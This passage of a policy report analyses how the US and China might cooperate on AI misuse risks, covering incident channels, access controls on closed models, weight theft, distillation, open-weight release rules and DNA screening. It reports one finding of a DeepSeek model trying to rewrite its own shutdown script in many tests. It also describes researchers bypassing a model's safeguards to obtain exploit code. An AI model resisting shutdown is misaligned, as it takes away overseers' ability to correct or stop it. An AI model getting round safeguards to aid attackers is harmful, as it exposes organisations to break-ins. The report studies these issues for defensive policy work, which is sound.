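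To run an incident channel, the two governments must do more than exchange practices. They must agree on what counts as an incident, or one may stay silent about an event that the other considers urgent. Triolo's list could help with this even if neither side promised restraint or gave up a capability. For example, they could agree that an AI agent's intrusion into a hospital network or a nuclear command system always calls for a warning.

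Promises not to attack would be much harder, for the reasons that weakened the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. A paper from Tsinghua CISS suggests that the two governments start by addressing misuse by non-state actors, with steps that include confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. This would leave the governments' own operations for later.

The choice of delegates will affect how much any of these approaches can achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders. A politician of that rank could approve decisions, but MacCarthy, Schonander and Triolo want the talks to include people who understand AI and cyber operations. Trade officials have the advantage of meeting often, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI.

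### What a channel can do without verification

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, the least demanding of the four kinds of agreement described earlier. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan would therefore judge them by whether they make each country more transparent to the other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation, not by whether they limit AI. Lonergan looks to the Cold War for evidence of what such measures can do.

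The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. They could check Johnson's claim by watching where the aircraft went.

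The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating close to each other. It did not need inspectors because captains could see for themselves whether the other side was following the rules. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

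AI incidents are harder to observe. The best evidence may be in the records of a company in the other country, which a foreign government can't inspect. A warning about an AI agent would therefore be like Johnson's message if the Soviet Union had been unable to see the aircraft. The channel could still correct an honest mistake quickly or help both sides shut down a criminal's servers. It could not prove that a state had nothing to do with an attack, or that its developers were using the safeguards they claimed to have.

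A government could also lie through the channel, for example by blaming criminals for its own operation. The main penalty would be that, if the other side discovered the lie, it would have little reason to believe later messages, including a true one sent in a more dangerous crisis. This gives both governments some incentive to be honest, but perhaps not enough when the operation is valuable and discovery seems unlikely.

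Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a permanent body, drawing on a closer precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The paper concludes that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides.

That precedent also has a serious weakness, which an AI channel could share: China can withdraw in protest. It cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to show its anger at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. When it cancelled them, its forces were holding large exercises around the island and the risk of an accident was unusually high.

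The two governments nevertheless have reasons to keep a channel open. Lonergan notes that both worry about AI's influence on decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that a 2021 Chinese policy paper warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. They wouldn't need complete trust to benefit. In the earlier payoff example, even a fairly suspicious state did better by guarding its models, as long as it had little to gain from cheating. Regular contact could plausibly build that much trust, but contact alone might not be enough if cheating offered a large gain.

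A drill would be an easy way to improve the channel before a real crisis. The expert in AI Safety in China who warned about malfunctions suggests joint or parallel exercises based on AI incidents. American and Chinese officials could work through an attack on a fictional hospital, using harmless records. They would learn whether anyone answers at night and how long a hosting company takes to identify a customer, without either side having to reveal a real weakness.

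## Keeping the most capable closed models away from attackers

Nonproliferation aims to keep attackers from getting a dangerous capability at all, whereas the incident channel is for use after something has gone wrong. Nonproliferation is easiest with closed models, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. But an attacker can still use the service under a false identity, steal the weights, or train a cheaper model on the service's answers. In June 2026 the US government went beyond the usual controls and barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, which provided a practical test of nonproliferation for AI.

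### The proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes AI controls modeled on those that keep enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that terrorists are less predictable than rival states, so governments must limit terrorists' access to chips, weights and dangerous model capabilities.

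Anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, where tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if someone had moved it to the wrong country. These controls are practical because few companies can make the chips, but they do little to stop an attacker who uses somebody else's model.

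The paper proposes securing model weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group or a disloyal employee. It also recommends several layers of safeguards, which governments would test because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that traditional licensing would suit AI developers, since good practice can change every year. They suggest presuming a developer partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause great harm.

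They don't expect these measures to be airtight. The aim is to gain time for governments to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

They think China might cooperate for the same reason that the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed: neither country gains if terrorists get the material. The comparison works better for model weights than for chips, because guarding uranium did not hold back Russian industry, whereas American chip controls hold back Chinese AI companies. Beijing could reasonably suspect that a scheme to track chips was also meant to hold them back.

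### Using the service

The simplest way for an attacker to use a closed model is to open an account. Developers can respond with identity checks, often called know-your-customer rules, a term from banking. A virologist who proves where she works could then get answers that the service refuses to give anonymous users.

Identity checks matter because attackers can keep trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful request has to get past three safeguards, each of which stops 90 percent of such requests independently of the others. One request in 1,000 gets through. Someone who sends 1,000 requests then has a good chance of at least one success:

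1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If the developer closes the account after ten requests, the chance falls to about 1 percent, provided that the attacker can't open another account.

Checks also allow tiered access, in which more trusted users get more capability. Anthropic had four main tiers for cybersecurity by August 2026, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

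| Users | Access |
|---|---|
| **General public** | Fable 5, with filters that block cybersecurity work useful to attackers |
| **Vetted security teams** | Weaker models with fewer blocks, and Mythos-class access planned |
| **Business customers of a scanning service** | Mythos 5 scans their code and suggests repairs, but they can't give it other instructions |
| **Selected partners protecting critical software** | Direct use of Mythos 5 |

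The scanning service is the most promising of these for wide use, because a customer who receives only a list of flaws and repairs can't ask the model to write an attack. Direct access becomes riskier as more organisations get it. If each partner had a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an attacker in during a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18 percent with 200 partners and over 99 percent with 5,000. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

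A treaty could require each government to make its developers check users before unlocking dangerous functions, watch for misuse, and close offending accounts. It would also need a way to warn other developers about banned users, because otherwise a person banned by an American company could apply to a Chinese one.

These controls fail when attackers use stolen identities, buy resold accounts or work for a legitimate customer. They also burden honest users. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and it admits that this has hurt its relationship with customers.

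### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights escapes all of these checks. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, defined five levels of security for weights according to the attackers they should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

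Hendrycks and colleagues aim for roughly the third level. Developers would restrict which employees can reach the weights, governments would help vet staff, and outside testers would try to break in. Reaching the highest level could take years and might require companies to remove many foreign researchers. In most American AI companies, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals, and forcing them out would send their skills abroad.

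The paper accepts the risk of theft by a superpower on the grounds that public release of the same weights would be far worse. A government that stole a model would have reasons to keep it secret, while a public copy would be available to every terrorist group. But that government might fail to protect its copy or might pass it to a state-backed group, so defenses that stop only criminals could still let them get the model indirectly.

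A treaty could set a minimum security level for models above an agreed capability threshold, require break-in tests, and oblige governments to report a theft quickly. Quick reporting would be especially useful because other countries could start fixing the flaws that the stolen model could find. But reporting a theft would be embarrassing, and a government might not know about it for months.

Such a treaty would probably not ban spying, so two governments could promise to protect their own companies' model weights while still trying to steal each other's. Better models also make weights harder to protect, since a model that finds unknown software flaws can help thieves attack the company that built it.

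### Training a copy on the answers

A developer can distill a stronger model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The copy may be less capable, but the original model's developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

American companies complained about this copying in February 2026. Lawfare reported Anthropic's estimate that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, a number a busy customer might reach through normal work. To catch the copying, a developer has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are coordinated.

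On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on an "industrial scale". According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said that DeepSeek had run campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used false accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered them.

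China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral, common technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports that the ministry accused Washington of seeking to monopolize computing power. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, but offered to discuss AI risks in the planned dialogue.

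The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its reply did not address the alleged use of false accounts, which would break the American companies' terms whatever the purpose. The accusations mostly concern reasoning and coding, which are valuable to any AI company. Coding skill can help hackers, so there is a real security concern, but the evidence also fits an ordinary commercial dispute.

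A treaty could separate the two by covering only dangerous capabilities, such as help with pathogens or breaking into computers. Governments would require developers to detect attempts to copy those capabilities and to share the patterns they found. Filters would help, because nobody can train a copy on blocked answers. The separation would be least reliable for cyberattacks, since a model that learns to write and repair software also learns much of what an attacker needs.

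Detection has its own drawbacks. The American agencies suggested that developers subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios hopes better detection will weaken companies that depend on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection may slow future copying, but it can't remove capabilities from existing copies.

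### Resolution 1540 as a model

Controls in two countries won't help much if attackers can work through a third. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 deals with a similar problem for weapons of mass destruction. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds even states that refused to join the weapons treaties. The resolution sets the duties, and each state carries them out through its own laws, police and border officials.

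An equivalent for AI might look like this:

| Duty under Resolution 1540 | Possible duty for AI |
|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking the weapons | Give them no access to restricted models |
| Outlaw attempts to make, acquire or use the weapons | Outlaw theft of restricted weights and use of a model to prepare an attack |
| Account for and protect dangerous materials | Record who holds restricted weights and protect them to an agreed level |
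| Control exports and brokers | Control transfers of weights, remote access and account resellers |
| Report to a Security Council committee | Report on national laws and on serious thefts |

Most states have no frontier developer, but many have data centres, cloud companies or resellers that an attacker could use. These states would therefore still have duties, though lighter ones than those of the United States or China.

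Resolution 1540 also has weaknesses that AI would make worse. It requires "appropriate" and "effective" laws without defining either word, and its committee can't punish a state that does little. Compliance would be harder to check for AI than for uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a model's service may have millions of users at once. Governments would also have to agree on which models to restrict before the other duties could have much effect.

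The United States and China could each veto such a resolution, so it would need support from both. Poorer countries might resent it even if it passed. Qi Haotian, who opposes broad limits on AI partly for the sake of these countries, wants cooperation to include technical help for countries with less capacity. Resolution 1540 invites states to offer that kind of help but doesn't require it.

### Mythos and Fable

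Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. By 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that checking and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. On 2 June the company added about 150 more organisations.

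Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction could only give defenders a head start. The value of that head start depended on how quickly they fixed their software.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which had stronger filters. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

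The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If so, blocking Fable gave almost no protection against that use. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

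The government's stated concern was broader. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in a letter that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. That concern applies more to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5, because Mythos had fewer safeguards. It also involves states, which a rule modelled on Resolution 1540 would not restrain.

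The order's legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department often sends private letters restricting particular chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Any country that agreed to control access to closed models would need clearer law.

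On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Four days later the government lifted the controls on both versions. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but in mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that only approved American users had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

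The case shows that a government can cut off a closed model within hours, which it could never do with a published one. It also shows that a control based on nationality is poorly suited to a service that identifies its users by account. The two sides had no common standard for deciding whether the bypass was serious. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. An international agreement would need a similar test, or each government could declare an emergency by its own criteria.

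### Who goes without

Restricting a defensive tool leaves some defenders without it. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks relied on. The Next Web reported that no European institution could see those findings at the time.

In June Anthropic agreed in principle to admit ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The export order then cut the agency off, while some early partners, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September. The long wait was avoidable, since ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos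 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Foreign users benefit when an American company repairs software used worldwide, but they benefit less if their hospitals or power companies depend on local software that no partner has examined.

The order also showed allies how much they depend on Washington. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the government's power over these models to Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he expects other countries to choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese. If enough choose the alternatives, American access controls will cover fewer of the world's users.

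China had less access than the allies. Anthropic turned down the Chinese think tank's request for Mythos at an unofficial meeting in Singapore, and US officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, relaying a *New York Times* report. The refusal is easy to defend on security grounds, because Chinese spies could also use a model that finds flaws for Chinese defenders. But it left Chinese hospitals and banks without a tool that their American counterparts could use. American officials would also face the same suspicion if they asked a Chinese company for its best model.

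Excluding rivals may also do little to preserve a lead over them. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June after years without outside investors. Yang, Liu and Osawa reported, citing three people familiar with its chief executive's thinking, that the release of Mythos Preview had prompted the decision to raise money. The model's abilities may have mattered more than China's exclusion from it, but either way DeepSeek responded by spending more.

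Project Glasswing offered the countries it left out nothing comparable to the civilian nuclear technology that states got under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One possible bargain would be for a developer to withhold access to its model but use it to scan software that Chinese or European hospitals rely on, then report the flaws to the software's makers. This would help defenders abroad and make the restriction look less like a way to keep customers. The reports would still need careful handling, because attackers could use them to break in until the makers fix the flaws.

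## Open-weight models and the defences that remain after release

Controls on closed models work because the developer runs the service. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off a user's access or shut the model down. An agreement on misuse can therefore control an open-weight model only before release. After that, governments depend on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as checks on people who order synthetic DNA.

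### Why a release is final

An order like the one against Fable 5 would do little to a model whose weights had been published. A government could tell websites to remove the file, but every copy on a private computer would keep working, and the developer would have no record of what people asked the model.

Most safeguards stop working once a model's weights are released, because the filters stay on the developer's servers and users can often remove the trained refusals. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

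Removing the filters can also affect a model's own behaviour. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the company's filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the earliest closed model that performs as well. By this measure, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four months behind. It did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

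AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others to an expert. It also ran longer simulated attacks on computer networks, in which GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI trusts the longer exercises less because it has few of them, and because either poor planning or a lack of hacking skill can cause a model to get stuck.

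The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes similar comparisons. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. Its *Open-weight models* page lists a separate index for cyber capability, which includes GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model.

| Tester | Open model | Capability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
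| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, so private results are probably a better guide to how it performs on unfamiliar work.

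It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, and its shorter 2026 figure suggests that the gap was closing. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and the next leading open model did not match them.

That model was Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test in July. On 41 tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the leading closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

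The two institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, an exercise of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to a large bank.

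Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also helped with cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

A model's price matters as well as its capability, because an attacker with a cheap model can afford to fail many times. AISI estimated that a long network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could use it to attempt the exercise about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

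### Who gains from open weights

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to publish weights. MacCarthy and Schonander say the companies want to embed their models in technology at home and abroad. Publishing also suits a company with too few advanced chips, since users supply the computing power. The Chinese government has helped these companies, but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warns that its support may not last and that it is unclear whether they can make enough money by publishing weights.

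The Chinese government has not settled how much risk it will accept. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for the world to encourage open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese leaders recognise the tension between these aims but insist on both.

American policy has also favoured open weights. A Biden administration report recommended no restrictions on them in July 2024. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan said open models had "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. The US government would prefer other countries to build on American models, but many developers now start with Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default and proposes a legal safe harbour for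 American developers who publish weights.

The White House's voluntary programme for reviewing new models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). This makes it awkward for Washington to ask Beijing to restrict them.

Open weights also benefit researchers, and some of AISI's own safety work depends on them. They give poorer countries a cheap model that local engineers can adapt and that no foreign government can cut off. The order against Fable 5 showed that this last advantage is real.

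Supporters also say that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while responding to its break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He points out that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

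### Testing before release

A treaty could require every developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights. The testers would have to examine the version that attackers will have, without the filters a hosted service would apply and after a serious attempt to train away the model's refusals.

Some companies already do part of this. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which it will test each model without external filters before releasing the weights.

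The results of even a good test can become outdated, because people can improve a model after downloading it. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but that further training more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting software flaws. An outside group would need a lot of skill and computing power to do the same, but a well-funded one might manage it. A treaty should therefore require a margin between the test result and the level that governments consider dangerous.

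Most governments could probably accept testing before release, because it costs little compared with training a model and doesn't limit what anyone builds. But testing prevents misuse only if a bad result can stop the release.

### A capability threshold for release

DeepSeek's policy includes such a rule. The company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

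| DeepSeek's tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| **L2** | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Comparison with the company's "red lines", safeguards, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| **L3** | At least equal to leading closed models | As for L2, plus written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

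This is a serious commitment from a company known for open releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek judges each risk separately, so a model with ordinary overall scores could still fail on biology. But ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee's members come from the company's management and staff, with outside experts invited only when necessary.

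The lowest tier, L1, has a subtler weakness. If a careless company publishes a model that crosses DeepSeek's red line for cyberattacks, DeepSeek could put any weaker model in L1 and publish it without comparing it with the red line. Several such releases could produce the compounding that Bengio and colleagues warn about. The journalist 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek will record both the risk a model adds and the cumulative risk, which could help if the company acts on the cumulative figure.

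A treaty could avoid this problem with a fixed threshold that applied regardless of what other companies had released. Governments would still have to agree on who sets the threshold. The burden on developers would be moderate, since a company that couldn't publish a model could still sell access to it. The rule would mostly affect Chinese companies, so Beijing might accept it more readily if it covered only a few measured dangers and left most releases unrestricted.

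Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, instead suggest a global tax that rises with a model's potential to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could reduce its bill by adding safety features or restricting access. Companies would be free to choose whether to take these measures, but officials would have to base the amount of the tax on a disputed estimate of uplift.

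### Delaying a release

The first real test of delay came in August 2026, when Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons.

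Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Publishing the list was probably more useful than the extra work on the model's safeguards, because users can remove safeguards but attackers can't use a flaw that has been fixed. However, two weeks was very little time to fix so many flaws.

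A treaty rule that delays release restricts developers less than a ban, and anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights. It is harder to decide when the delay should begin, because a company that wanted to publish early could claim to have finished the model months before it did.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training data

If a model never learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less. Developers can try to keep the model from learning this by filtering the training data.

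The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from some models' data beforehand. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. These models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

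The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier systems, which might be able to infer more of the missing knowledge.

Results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained it further on data from 110 of those viruses. It then gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity. In this case the missing data was available elsewhere, so researchers could restore part of the ability.

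A treaty on general chatbots would miss many biological AI tools. Chan and colleagues cite a detailed assessment of 57 advanced biological AI tools, which found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Filtering is also much less promising for cyberattacks, because a model learns about software flaws from the same code and manuals that teach it to program. Axios reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise in controlled environments, and removing documents would not have prevented that. A treaty could sensibly require filtering for a narrow list of biological topics, but other countries would struggle to check compliance because developers keep their training data secret.

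### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who has designed a dangerous virus on a computer still needs physical genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point, because the check works whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or none.

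Current screening of DNA orders has gaps. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their test orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft found that screening software often missed toxic proteins that AI had redesigned. Suppliers then updated the software, which caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Chan and colleagues explain that older systems look for similarity to known threats, so they can miss a new sequence with the same function. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so they do not need to order it.

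No treaty expressly requires suppliers to screen. Resolution 1540 leaves each government to decide how to control weapons materials, and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't provide for inspections. Many large suppliers follow a voluntary industry protocol, but companies that screen bear costs that competitors can avoid by not screening. A 2024 American framework applied only to purchases made with federal research money, and President Trump ordered officials to replace it in 2025. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025.

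An international duty to screen DNA orders and customers would stop attackers from turning to careless suppliers. It would also demand much less of China and the United States than a limit on AI would, since neither country needs to sell dangerous DNA to unvetted buyers in order to compete. This may be the best agreement available for preventing biological attacks, but it would have to cover machines that make DNA on site as well as mail orders.

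### Finding and repairing software flaws

Patching a software flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it. But Project Glasswing showed that AI finds flaws faster than people can patch them, and everyone who runs the software then has to install each patch.

AI has made the last step more urgent. Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before they send an update to users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use such repairs to the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users were protected. It succeeded against six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers may therefore need to keep repairs private until the update is ready, or send updates much sooner.

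International duties to report and repair software flaws are weak. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed that states should encourage people to report flaws responsibly, but the norm is voluntary. Since September 2026, the European Union's stricter Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and its repair duties start in late 2027. The act also applies to foreign companies that sell products in Europe.

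Governments also have a reason to leave security flaws unfixed, because their own hackers use them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours, and American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. A treaty that required both governments to disclose every flaw would therefore make them give up flaws they could use for hacking. They might agree more easily to disclose flaws in hospital equipment and other systems that neither admits to attacking.

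### Watching for outbreaks

Disease surveillance can limit the harm from a biological attack, though it doesn't prevent one. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater or patient samples even if they don't know whether an outbreak is natural or who caused it. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier means starting the response with one eighth as many cases.

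Outbreak reporting is the most binding of the three defences. The International Health Regulations require 196 states to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that an event may be an international emergency. But the regulations set no penalty for failing to do so. The organisation learned of the first COVID-19 cluster from public reports, before China had formally notified it. The United States rejected the latest amendments to the regulations in 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

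The Federation of American Scientists recommends better public health planning and cyber resilience for the cases that prevention misses, but warns against using them as an excuse to allow preventable risks.

### Where cybercrime treaties help

Cybercrime treaties help governments catch attackers. Members of the Budapest Convention must be able to order companies to preserve data quickly, and each keeps a contact point available 24 hours a day. Investigators could use these powers to preserve a hosting company's records when criminals run an open model on rented servers.

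China has not joined that convention, but it has signed a newer UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony. Human rights groups object that the new convention could help repressive governments obtain data on their critics.

Neither convention covers much about releasing a model. Both include a provision for members to outlaw the distribution of hacking tools, but only tools designed or adapted mainly for crime. A general-purpose model that also writes ordinary software would not fit that description. The treaties therefore work best against people who have attacked or are preparing to, and they do little when a government shelters the attackers.

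### The adaptation buffer

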